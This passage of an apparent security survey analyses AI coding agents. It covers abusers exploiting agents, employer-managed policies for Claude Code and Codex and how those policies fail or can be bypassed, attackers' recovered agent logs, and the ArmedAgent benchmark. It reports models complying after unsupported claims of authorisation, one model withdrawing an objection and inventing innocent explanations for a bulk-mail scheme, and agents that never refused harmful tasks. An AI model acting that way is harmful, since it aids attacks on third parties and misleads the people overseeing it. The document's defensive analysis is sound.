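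Abusers often got access in ways that no password could prevent. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device. Twenty-eight described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was still good, and other abusers obtained passwords through threats or violence. Some set up two-factor authentication on the victim's account with the codes sent to the abuser's phone, so the security feature protected the abuser's access from the victim.

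These are counts of participants who raised a subject, so they don't show how common each method is. All the survivors were women, and most had left the relationship. The study still shows why the usual threat models fail here. They assume that the device's owner, the account holder and the person who needs protection are the same person, but an abuser may be both the owner and the account holder.

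*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), a more recent study of smartphones, assumes the same attacker, a partner with physical access and limited technical skill who may have registered a fingerprint or face on the device. It explores whether a phone could detect who is using it and what they are doing, to give its owner evidence. The person holding the phone is often a friend or relative doing nothing wrong, so software that treated every unfamiliar user as an intruder would raise many false alarms.

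Neither study tested an AI agent, but both suggest how one could make abuse easier. A UI-bound adversary can do only what the interface offers, and an agent's interface accepts almost any request in plain language. An abuser searching years of messages by hand needs a long time alone with the device, but an agent could do the search while the victim is out of the room. Some abusers in Freed and colleagues' study impersonated victims to friends and possible employers, which would be easier with an agent that has access to the victim's email. An agent that runs scheduled tasks could also keep reporting on a victim after the abuser who set it up has left.

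The agent's records create another risk. Someone planning to leave an abusive partner might ask the agent about housing or legal help, and a partner with the same login could read the conversation. Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that their abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. Agent logs could help a victim prove the abuse, but only if the abuser can't read or erase them.

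Freed and colleagues recommend that designers review each new feature from an abuser's point of view before releasing it. For an agent, reviewers might check whether everyone affected can see which accounts are connected and which tasks are running. Freed and colleagues also considered hidden passwords that open a harmless version of an account, but noted that an abuser might recognise the software and that victims might struggle to use it under pressure.

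Removing an abuser's spyware may provoke more severe violence, so Freed and colleagues suggest tools that let a victim limit what the abuser learns without cutting off access completely. An agent that automatically locked out a suspicious user and alerted the account holder could put a victim in danger, because the account holder may be the abuser.

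## Employer policy on an employee's machine

In an abusive household, the account holder may be the person the user needs protection from. A work laptop usually involves a similar but much milder conflict, because the company holds the account and owns the machine while the developer uses it. The company wants to limit what the agent does with company code and customer data. The developer may find those limits annoying, and may also worry about what the company can make the agent do. Both concerns apply to managed settings, which an organisation imposes and which take precedence over the user's own.

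### How a policy reaches the laptop

A company can deliver its policy from the AI provider's server, through device-management software, or as a file in a system folder. Anthropic documents all three routes for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar ones for Codex. With device-management software, IT staff can configure many laptops remotely. For Claude Code, the software installs a configuration profile on a Mac, and on Windows it writes to a part of the registry (the system's settings database) that ordinary users can't change.

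| Route | Who can write the policy | When it loads | If the agent can't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, server | Owners of the company's Claude organisation | At startup, then hourly | Uses the last stored copy, or starts without a server policy if there is none, unless someone has required the policy |
| Claude Code, device management or system file | Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop, including IT staff working remotely | At startup; most later changes also reach open sessions | Starts without a missing policy, but refuses to start if the policy is malformed |
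| Codex, server | Workspace administrators with permission to set Codex policy | At startup, from a recent stored copy or the server | The command-line tool has refused to start since February 2026, although OpenAI's documentation described it as continuing |
| Codex, device management (Mac) or system file | Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop, including IT staff working remotely | At startup | Skips a missing file of default settings |

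The server route doesn't require the company to control the laptop. The developer only has to log in with the company's account, so Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* recommends this route for companies without device management. The other routes rely on the operating system to stop ordinary users from changing the policy. A developer with administrator rights can still change it, which is partly why device-management software can reinstall a policy on a schedule.

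Neither the device policy on a developer's laptop nor the server policy from Anthropic's admin console covers every session. A session in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on the laptop, so a company that allows cloud sessions also needs a server policy. Claude Cowork sessions on the laptop normally read the device policy but never fetch the server policy. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so other AI tools on the laptop need their own policies.

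GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, takes its managed settings from a file in one of the employer's code repositories, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Anyone who can change that repository's default branch can therefore change the policy. The employer gets a history of every edit and can require a second person to review each one. But an intruder with a stolen GitHub token, like those used by the Hades worm, could also change the policy if the token allowed changes to that branch.

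### Limits and starting values

Codex separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults the next time it starts. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

OpenAI uses the same division for its own staff. Its published example makes the sandbox a requirement but turns on automatic review of approval requests through an ordinary setting. This split is sensible because a mistake in reviewing a request does less damage if the command still can't leave the sandbox.

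Command rules in Codex's requirements can forbid a command or make Codex ask first, but they can't allow one, so a company can use them only to restrict the agent further. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a similar principle for websites, where an administrator's permission for an operation doesn't count as the employee's approval, and the employee's approval can't override an administrator's restriction.

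Some of Claude Code's managed settings are limits and others are only defaults, but their names don't make the difference obvious. Developers can change the model the company sets unless the company also restricts the list of available models. They can also add their own allow rules to the company's, but the company's deny rules take precedence.

The company can stop developers from adding allow rules by making Claude Code ignore every permission rule outside the managed policy. This also disables the developers' own deny rules. A developer's rule against reading a folder of personal documents, for example, would stop working unless the company copied it into the managed policy. Anthropic tells administrators to move any deny rules they rely on into that policy, but an administrator is unlikely to know about a rule that one employee wrote for a private folder.

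### When a company has several policies

Claude Code ranks a server policy above device management, and device management above the system file. On Windows, it also reads a registry entry that the user can write without administrator rights, but only if no administrator has set a policy.

Let $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ be the administrators' sources, from the highest rank to the lowest, each treated as a set of settings. By default, Claude Code finds the first source that isn't empty,

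$$k = \min\{i : S_i \neq \varnothing\},$$

and takes nearly the whole policy from $S_k$. Codex makes the choice separately for each requirement $f$:

$$k(f) = \min\{i : f \in S_i\}.$$

The difference matters when one of the sources contains very little. Suppose a company uses device management to deny every `aws` command, and someone later uses Anthropic's admin console to add a company announcement. The server source now contains a setting, so Claude Code uses it and ignores the device policy, including the ban on `aws`. Under Codex's rule, a ban in the lower source would still apply because the higher source has no setting for it.

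Claude Code gives no warning when it skips a source, although its status command lists skipped sources. A few locks apply whichever administrator's source sets them, such as the one that limits sandboxed commands to network addresses the company has approved. Since version 2.1.242, a company can tell Claude Code to merge its sources. Claude Code then combines lists and uses the strictest value of each lock. But it also adds allow rules and hooks from lower-ranked sources to the policy, so Anthropic advises merging only when administrators control every source below the highest.

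Codex has a similar risk when a company writes policies for different groups. According to OpenAI's documentation in June 2026, Codex used only the first group rule that matched a user and didn't fill gaps from later ones. By November, OpenAI allowed several policies to apply to the same person, but an administrator can mark one so that, when it matches, Codex skips everything below it, including the restrictions meant for the whole workspace. An administrator making a small exception for one team could remove those restrictions by accident, although the console can preview the result for an affected user.

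### What a policy on the laptop can enforce

Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that users on unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. The September version contained the same warning, word for word.

The weakness is that Claude Code applies the policy on the laptop, and whoever controls the laptop decides which software runs there. Anthropic's server supplies the policy but can't confirm that the program receiving it is following it.

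OpenAI's developers accept the same limit for Codex. Codex signs its stored copy of the policy to prevent simple tampering, according to a February note in *cloud-requirements* (2026), a page from a public copy of Codex's source code. If the signature is wrong, or the copy has expired or belongs to a different user, Codex ignores it and fetches a new one. The developer who wrote the note adds that "determined circumvention is outside of our threat model".

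This limit is reasonable for a vendor, but it excludes the employee, a legitimate user who might prefer not to follow the employer's policy. The usual argument for excluding local attackers is about malware, so it doesn't cover this case.

Even if nobody could bypass the policy, it would also do little to protect the company's servers from the developer. A developer who has the cloud keys can type an `aws` command in another window if the policy stops the agent from running it. In the notation used earlier, the policy reduces $A$, what the agent may do, but leaves $L$, what the account may do, unchanged.

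A client-side policy is much better at protecting willing employees from the agent's mistakes. If a developer accepts the company's limits, the `aws` ban still works when the model misinterprets a request or follows instructions planted in a web page. The policy also saves each developer from working out a safe configuration alone. The company runs into problems when it treats the policy as proof of what its staff did, for example by assuring a customer that no agent could have sent data outside the company.

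Anthropic recommends device management for stronger enforcement because it lets the operating system protect the settings file from the user. Checks on the company's servers and network don't rely on the laptop. An administrator can set different Codex sandbox rules for different host names, but OpenAI warns that a host name only helps Codex choose a policy and doesn't prove which device Codex is running on.

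### Starting without the policy or refusing to start

An agent that can't fetch its policy can either start anyway (failing open) or refuse to start (failing closed). Claude Code's default depends on whether the laptop already has a stored copy of the policy.

When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the server policy. If the policy takes longer, or the developer was already signed in but has no stored copy, the session opens and briefly runs without the server's restrictions while the fetch continues. If the fetch fails, Claude Code warns the developer and continues without them, but any device policy still applies.

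Later sessions start with the stored copy and fetch a new one in the background. But Claude Code doesn't use stored proxies, API addresses or login credentials until the server confirms them, because a false proxy address in the stored copy could redirect the request meant to check it.

A company can use the setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit if it can't get a fresh policy from the server. A new laptop won't have this setting until its first successful fetch, so the company needs to deliver it through device management or a system file to cover the first session. The login commands still work, so that a developer whose login has expired can log in again.

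By late November, Anthropic, as well as the employer, could require the policy for Team and Enterprise logins stored on the machine, an option missing from the September documentation. When Anthropic requires it, a developer can't start a session if the login has expired, or if Claude Code has neither the policy nor a recent stored copy. The employer's own setting is stricter because it requires a fresh policy each time.

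OpenAI's documentation for Codex appears to have lagged behind its software. In June 2026, *Managed configuration* still said that Codex would continue without the server's requirements if it had no valid copy and the fetch failed. But *Commit graph* (2026), a public copy of Codex's change log, records a change on February 27 that made the command-line tool fail closed instead. The developer planned to extend the change later to the app server, which other Codex interfaces use. A company that relied on the documentation would have underestimated the command-line tool's protection.

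Failing open is most dangerous when the machine has no copy of the policy. A new laptop, for example, may have working cloud keys but no restrictions on the agent. A copy from yesterday probably still contains the ban on `aws`. Under its newer requirement, Anthropic treats a recent copy as good enough, which avoids the worst case without stopping everyone's work whenever a fetch fails. However, a restriction the employer added an hour ago may not apply yet.

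Failing closed may disrupt developers less than it first seems, because Claude Code fetches the policy from the same Anthropic address that it uses to reach the model. If that address is completely unreachable, a developer couldn't do much with the agent anyway. Failing closed is more disruptive when only the policy check fails, because it blocks an agent that would otherwise work.

A personal Codex user described such a failure in August 2026, in the OpenAI forum thread *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*. Codex blocked its browser and computer-use features because it couldn't verify an administrator's policy, although the user had no employer workspace and no local policy. An old setting on the user's Windows machine caused the error by pointing to a copy of Codex that no longer existed. Other people reported similar errors on Macs and Linux, perhaps for different reasons. Codex blocked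 only two features, but a whole company could lose its agents in the same way.

A policy can also contain errors. Claude Code refuses to start if a policy file on the laptop is invalid, even when the server provides a valid one. For smaller errors, it gives an unreadable lock its strictest value, and if it can't read a list of deny rules, it ignores the allow rules that came with them. Without this precaution, a typo could remove an agent's limits while leaving all the matching permissions in place.

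Anthropic makes some exceptions where the strictest reading of an invalid setting would cause more trouble. Claude Code ignores an unreadable minimum version number and an invalid value for the setting that stops it from running when the sandbox is unavailable, so a typo in either can't lock out every developer in the company. It also ignores an invalid value for the setting that turns off all hooks, because the strictest reading would turn off the company's own hooks too.

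Even a valid policy may not stop a feature that is already in use. If an Owner turns off Remote Control, the feature that lets a web page direct a local session, connected sessions can continue for about an hour until they refresh the policy. OpenAI lets administrators stop employees from enabling computer use on a locked Mac, but this doesn't turn the feature off on Macs where it is already enabled. If one of those Macs were stolen, the company would need to deal with it directly.

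### What an employer can send to an agent

Managed settings also let a company act on its employees' machines. A server policy can include hooks that run commands, a proxy that routes the agent's traffic, and instructions for the model. A company might use these to log every file edit or to explain its coding rules to the model.

An employer can usually install software on a company laptop anyway, but the server route also reaches laptops the company doesn't manage, including ones employees own. A hook on such a laptop runs with the employee's permissions and could read family photographs or tax records as easily as company code. The employee has accepted the company's authority over the work account, but not necessarily over the rest of the machine.

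An intruder with an Owner's login would have the same power over everyone who receives the policy. Open sessions check for policy changes every hour, so the intruder could reach most active developers within an hour without first infecting their laptops. The intruder could also weaken the company's restrictions, because the server policy outranks the one on the device. For this reason, Anthropic advises companies to limit the Owner role to trusted staff. Its audit records show who changed a policy, along with the old and new values.

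Before applying the riskier server settings in an interactive session, Claude Code asks the employee to approve them.

| Setting from the server | Does the employee have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Hooks and other settings that run commands | Yes |
| Network proxies and API addresses | Yes |
| Changes that weaken the sandbox or let a proxy read its traffic | Yes, since version 2.1.251 |
| Recording the full text of requests to the model | Yes |
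| Turning off usage reporting to Anthropic | No |
| Instructions for the model | No, since version 2.1.260 |

The approval protects the employee from the employer, which is unusual in a system built to enforce the employer's policy. But Claude Code closes if the employee refuses, so someone who needs it for work may feel unable to say no. They still learn that the company wants to run a command or redirect traffic. If an intruder sent the change, an employee who didn't expect it could ask the IT department about it.

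That protection depends on the employee seeing the dialog, and Claude Code can't show it everywhere. In the chat panel of the Visual Studio Code extension, the Code tab of the desktop app and automated runs, Claude Code applies the settings for that session without approval. It asks for approval at the next interactive terminal session. A developer who never uses the terminal could run the company's hooks every day without seeing the dialog.

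According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.207 an automated run recorded the settings as approved even though nobody was present to approve them, so later interactive sessions didn't prompt the employee for approval either.

Anthropic describes the dialog as part of delivering settings from a server. It would give employees little protection against settings that arrive through device management, because whoever can change those settings can already run commands on the laptop. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in exempting managed hooks from Codex's hook review. Its server can specify such a hook but doesn't supply the script, so the employer normally has to install the script separately through device management.

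### Instructions that need no approval

Since version 2.1.260, a company has been able to send Claude Code a managed CLAUDE.md file, containing instructions for the model, without the employee's approval. Anthropic reasons that these instructions are only text, and that Claude still needs permission to use tools while following them. Another reason not to require approval is that companies will often change their coding rules, and employees who had to approve each change might start to approve everything, including new hooks.

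The argument is weaker when the same policy supplies both the instructions and the permissions, because the permission system protects the employee from bad instructions only if someone other than the person writing them controls the permissions. Anthropic's list of settings that need approval doesn't include allow rules or the descriptions that auto mode's classifier uses to identify which outside addresses the company trusts. An intruder in the admin console could change what Claude tries to do and also reduce the checks on it.

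Employees also have reason to know what the instructions say. A developer who asks the agent for an honest review of a company tool would want to know if the employer had told the agent to be positive. Anthropic could show employees the current instructions without asking them to approve every edit. That would keep most of the convenience for the company and let employees see when someone else is directing their agent.

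### Policy helpers

A policy helper is a program that calculates a laptop's policy when Claude Code starts. A company might use one to give contractors stricter rules than permanent staff without preparing a separate file for each group. Enterprise customers now need this less because the server can deliver different settings to different groups.

In *PolicyHelpers Are a Little Too Helpful*, an analysis for the security company Origin, Barclay (2026) examined how much authority these programs have. A helper runs as the user who started the session, normally has ten seconds to finish, and can run again at regular intervals. It can supply both settings and instructions that take priority over the user's own. Its output replaces the policy file that named it.

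Claude Code doesn't log what the helper returns. Barclay, who studied version 2.1.154, points out that investigators can't later recover the settings and instructions a session received. They can find the helper on the disk, but its output may have depended on the date, the user or something else that has since changed. A company can make its own helper keep a record, but an intruder who replaced that helper would have no reason to keep one.

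Installing a helper requires administrator rights, so an intruder who can do it already has considerable control over the machine. Barclay accepts that steering Claude this way adds little. The greater attraction is that the helper runs again whenever the user starts Claude Code, and a company's security staff may expect it to be there. Barclay adds that many security teams already filter out the alerts Claude causes because there are so many. The best chance to detect a malicious helper is when someone first adds it to the policy, so Barclay recommends monitoring changes to the policy files and registry entries.

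Claude Code accepts a helper only from device management or a system file, never from the server. Barclay finds this odd, since the server normally ranks highest. But the restriction prevents an intruder who has stolen an Owner's login from using the server to install a helper.

To keep others from adding helpers, Barclay advises companies to set at least a minimal policy at the highest level available. A server policy does this, because Claude Code doesn't run a helper named on the laptop when the server supplies any settings. But unless the company has turned on merging, a minimal server policy also makes Claude Code ignore most of the device policy, which is harder for an employee to change. A company that distrusts intruders and some of its employees should therefore put its full policy in both places.

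## Users who direct agents to do harm

A client-side policy works best for employees who accept it. Someone who wants an agent to break into another company's server has no reason to accept local limits and usually controls the computer where the harness enforces them.

Vendors designed most local controls to protect the user, so these controls offer little protection when the user is the attacker. Permission prompts go to the attacker, who can approve them. Folder trust protects the attacker from other people's hostile projects. A sandbox protects the attacker's own files. One with no network connection would also stop an attack on a remote server, but the attacker can turn the connection on. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' recovered AI sessions, describes a credential thief who had approved 121 command patterns in advance so that the agent rarely had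 to ask for permission.

The usual argument for excluding local attackers doesn't apply to a user who directs an agent to do harm, because the harm is to someone else's machine and the agent contributes skill and time to the attack.

Protection has to come from the target's own defences or from the AI provider's misuse safeguards. The model may refuse a request, separate software may screen it, and the provider's staff may look for patterns across sessions and ban accounts. These safeguards run on the provider's servers, so the attacker can't edit them, just as the Nx malware couldn't edit Claude's refusals. None of them apply to a model that the attacker runs on their own hardware.

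### One attacker's session logs

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (OALABS, June 2026) documents one such user in detail. An attacker broke into a server, copied Claude Code and Codex onto it, and used them to attack other organisations. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working folder and passed it to OALABS, a malware research group. Both agents had kept their logs on the server, so the researchers could read the attacker's requests, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and any policy violations. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

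Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who did almost everything through Claude. The requests were often vague, and Claude reportedly worked out which services were exposed, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data.

Across those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. OALABS attributes the low count mainly to the attacker presenting the work as authorised testing. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were also at least a generation old by then, which may have helped the attacker. Most of the blocks came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Help Net Security notes that the models often recognised that a genuine security test wouldn't involve this, but the attacker eventually got a list of suggestions.

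The logs are good evidence of what the attacker asked for and what the agents did. They don't show that the attacker made any money. They also can't show how much the attacker would have achieved without an agent, although the requests suggest not much.

Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions can't be read as a refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests, some of them harmless. The attacker once asked Claude to edit a CV, for example. OALABS also found older sessions in the same folders from a software developer, the previous owner of that copy of Claude Code, so the total may include some innocent work. The logs also come from only one attacker, who carelessly left them on a stranger's server. People whom the safeguards stopped at the first attempt would leave little evidence to recover.

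The safeguards did hinder the investigators at OALABS, who ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs.

### What Talos found in other attackers' logs

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs from many attackers. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos doesn't give the number of attackers or sessions, and the amount of evidence varies a lot between cases. Two sessions from one user contained more than 4,200 agent actions. For the credential thief with the 121 approved commands, Talos recovered only instruction files, tools and their output, with no conversation.

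Talos concludes that the safeguards "are not functioning as expected", because an unsupported claim of permission was often enough to get a model to comply, but the results in its own cases are more mixed than this conclusion suggests.

| User | What the model did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Built the basic tool, then objected repeatedly | The user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, kept arguing with it |
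| Operator of a bulk-mail system | Objected that the messages were deceptive, then withdrew the objection | The model built and ran most of the system |
| Attacker of apps inside the messaging service Telegram | Refused | The user switched to a model without safeguards, which helped to copy records of over 1,300 people |
| Novice looking for flaws that companies pay to hear about | Often asked for proof of authorisation, but sometimes went on without it | The user pressed for more serious flaws, with little idea of where to look |
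| Security tester, possibly genuine | Refused some attacks on live systems and helped with others | About 1.9 million password guesses against one site, with no successful login |

In the OALABS logs, a user building a traffic-flooding tool at first claimed to be testing a home network. The real purpose became clear when strangers' televisions began to connect, but the model had already supplied the basic tool, so its objection came too late. Most of the other blocks in the logs also came too late. A safeguard that judges each request by itself works poorly when the early steps of a harmful task look ordinary.

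The bulk-mail case is less excusable. The model had identified the recipients as customers of other companies and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". But when the user said the addresses came from an old service of their own, the model accepted this and even invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. The files it was working on contained the evidence against the user's claim, so better judgement would have helped. In many other cases, the model had no way to find out whether the user was lying.

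Refusals also help only if the user doesn't go elsewhere. The Telegram attacker went elsewhere and had considerable success. The builder of the traffic tool stayed and argued, so a refusal can still take up a lot of an unskilled user's time. Talos found that novices generally ended up with tools that worked poorly, while skilled attackers gained far more. The 14 breaches in the OALABS logs are hard to reconcile with that finding. The attacker in those logs may have chosen easier targets, but neither source provides a comparison that would show whether this explains the difference.

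Talos's method selects for careless attackers and for people who used agents that keep logs. It would miss users who gave up after a refusal and left nothing worth exposing. The collection is therefore useful for learning how safeguards fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

### What providers see

A provider can examine activity across all its accounts, including those of attackers whose logs never leak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, influence campaigns and surveillance. The company chose the cases as its most notable ones, not as typical misuse.

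The cyber cases support OALABS on the question of skill. In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a comparable campaign in September 2025, in which a state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 targets, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. The two counts may use different standards, so comparing them doesn't measure progress, but the change in who could attempt such a campaign is striking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations and questions the usual practice of judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication or range of techniques.

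In most of the operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic says that none of them depended on an entirely novel technique. Attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but some breaches took only two or three hours. Organisations can therefore keep using the defences they already know, though they have less time to react. Google's analysts have seen at least one case that patching could not have prevented. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that a criminal group used a flaw unknown to the software's maker, with an exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop.

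Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but often after serious harm. The hacktivist had already taken between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. Monitoring also sometimes depends on outside help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. Claude had refused that user's most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but the user then had it write the story with anonymous sources.

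Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their extra safeguards. The safeguards may explain this, but people also had less opportunity to misuse these models. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after releasing them, and that Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. A provider can also report only the misuse it detects.

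### Testing agents with harmful requests

Recovered logs can't show how different models respond to the same request, which takes a controlled test. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, built one for coding agents that control a robot arm. The agent looks at the scene through a camera and writes code to move the arm, and it can also read files and email. Their benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in three groups:

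- An unaware user makes an innocent request that is dangerous in the circumstances, such as switching on a cooker under an empty pot. The agent should notice and warn the user.
- A malicious user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- An innocent user asks for ordinary work, but an email, software update or other content contains an attacker's instructions. The agent should ignore them.

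The unaware user doesn't fit either of the security models designers usually use, because there is no attacker and the person who gives the order may be the one harmed.

Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models in Codex, one at three levels of reasoning effort. They report percentages, which correspond to the counts below. Three of the settings seem to have seven malicious-user tasks instead of eight.

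| Model | Unaware user: unsafe outcomes | Malicious user: unsafe outcomes | Injected content: unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 17 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 |

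The models never refused, asked for confirmation or warned the user. GPT-6 Astra at low effort caused no harm in four of the malicious tasks, but only because it tried to do what the user asked and failed. More reasoning made it better at the task and therefore more harmful. Its unsafe outcomes rose from 26 at low effort to 27 at medium and 33 at high. The set of tasks is small, and nearly all of the increase came at the highest setting.

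The zero refusals are the strongest result, but the harmful requests may be milder than "harmful" suggests. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real robot arm, once each. The three malicious tasks were to draw offensive things on a whiteboard: some swearing, a crude sexual sketch and the Nazi flag. Many people would think an agent should write a swear word on its owner's whiteboard if asked, so obeying that request is poor evidence that the agent would help to injure someone.

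The descriptions of one unaware-user task also conflict. The text describes a request to carry a cup of water along a path that passes over a computer's memory module, but the picture caption describes a request to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, which is an explicit order to do the damage.

Sun and Zhang name RoboHarm, another 2026 benchmark, as the closest to theirs. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests in a harness designed for robots. The RoboHarm paper's title states that models that refuse in chat comply when they control an arm. Older benchmarks such as SafeAgentBench mostly cover household hazards that are obvious from the instruction. All of these benchmarks involve physical harm, so they don't show how current coding agents respond to a request to attack a computer. OpenAI has its own test for that and uses it to compare levels of access to its models.

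### When the same request is legal for one person and criminal for another

Some harmful requests are easy to recognise. Sun and Zhang express this with a function $h$, which equals 1 if the information given to it is enough to conclude that carrying out an instruction would be unsafe. Let $I$ be the instruction, $K$ the model's general knowledge and $O$ what it can observe. Some dangers are clear from the instruction, so $h(I, K) = 1$. Others become clear only when the agent looks at the scene:

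$$h(I, K) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad h(I, K, O) = 1.$$

Suppose two people ask an agent to find weaknesses in a shop's website and prove that an intruder could use them. The shop has hired one of the two people, and the other is a thief. The instruction, the website and the commands are identical, so $h(I, K, O) = 0$ for both. The two cases differ in whether the shop's owner agreed. If $z$ is the fact that the owner did not agree, then $h(I, K, O, z) = 1$, but $z$ is not in the project folder or on the website. Whether the owner agreed may be recorded in a contract that the agent has never seen.

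A model can ask for the contract, as some did in Talos's logs. One asked a user for a written scope or a link to the company's bug bounty programme. Asking is sensible and probably deters some users who have neither. But the model can't normally contact the system's owner to check whether a document is real, and a real programme may still exclude the system under test. One workspace that Talos examined listed the permitted hosts, the forbidden ones and the payment for each kind of flaw. It appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher, but Talos, like the model, could judge that only by appearances.

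OALABS's editor argues against making models refuse more of this work, because defenders would lose more than attackers, who can use less restricted models such as Kimi. The evidence partly supports this. Safeguards obstructed OALABS's own investigation, and the Telegram attacker switched models. The argument is weaker for requests such as pricing stolen data for sale, which a model can refuse without obstructing legitimate work.

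### Extra access for known users

Providers can also base how much help they give on who the customer is. In August 2026, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for security work into two tiers (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. It removes the separate filter that screens security requests for ordinary users, but the model can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test.

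OpenAI compared how often its models completed a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95%. The filter made almost no difference to these requests because the general model refused nearly all of them without it.

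A rate of 1.5% is far better than the recovered logs would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the models OALABS's attacker used, and it may refuse more often. But OpenAI chose the requests, and a result on a fixed set doesn't predict what happens when someone spends hours changing the request after each refusal.

The tiers address a real problem. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in, and that Blue fixes this. The tiers let known professionals use a model that will write exploits, and ordinary users lose little by not having one.

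Knowing that a customer is a professional tester doesn't establish $z$, whether the shop's owner agreed, which can change with every job. It does make an attack on a stranger less likely and gives the police a starting point for an investigation.

Governments have used identity more crudely to restrict access. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. OpenAI limited the first release of Sol to approved customers at the government's request. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said he had reviewed research on Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. Regardless of Fable's risks, a user's nationality is even weaker evidence than a job title that a target has agreed to a test.

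### Stolen and resold accounts

Checking identity helps only if the person who passed the check is the one using the account. In the OALABS case, the attacker was using a stolen copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a developer who designed websites with it. Someone broke into the developer's machine on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later the whole installation was on a server that the attacker controlled. The attacker's folder also held other stolen Claude installations, so the attacker probably did this regularly.

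Talos saw signs of the same thing in some of its cases, and Anthropic found it repeatedly. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing their own traffic with that of the keys' owners. Another group, linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang, used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and the provider's records attribute those attacks to the victim. If the provider then bans the account, it bans the wrong customer, as it would if malware had given orders to the victim's agent.

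Such credentials are easy to find. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free sample of infostealer data from 5,871 infected machines, released on Telegram on August 2, 2026. Okta found Anthropic login tokens from 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working keys for other AI services. Someone who copies a valid login token into another browser can skip the password and any second check, because the service treats the login as already complete.

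Okta, which sells identity software, says that a majority of the machines held AI-related tokens. That is true only if Google logins count as AI-related, and those logins also cover email and everything else in a Google account. Okta judged whether most tokens were still valid from their expiry dates and didn't report trying them, so some may no longer have worked. Even so, the data was only a small free sample of what thieves offer.

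Other people sell access without stealing an account. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes resellers who offer AI services at discounts of 70% to 90%. One of them, Poison Claude, pooled accounts that came with free trial credit and passed its customers' requests through them. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. The provider sees requests from the pool and may know nothing about the people behind them. Many buyers just want a cheaper coding assistant, or live in countries that the provider doesn't serve, so the few attackers among them are hard to identify.

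The buyers take risks too, since the reseller can read everything they send. Anthropic describes one reseller that secretly supplied a different model in place of Claude and stole its customers' real Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

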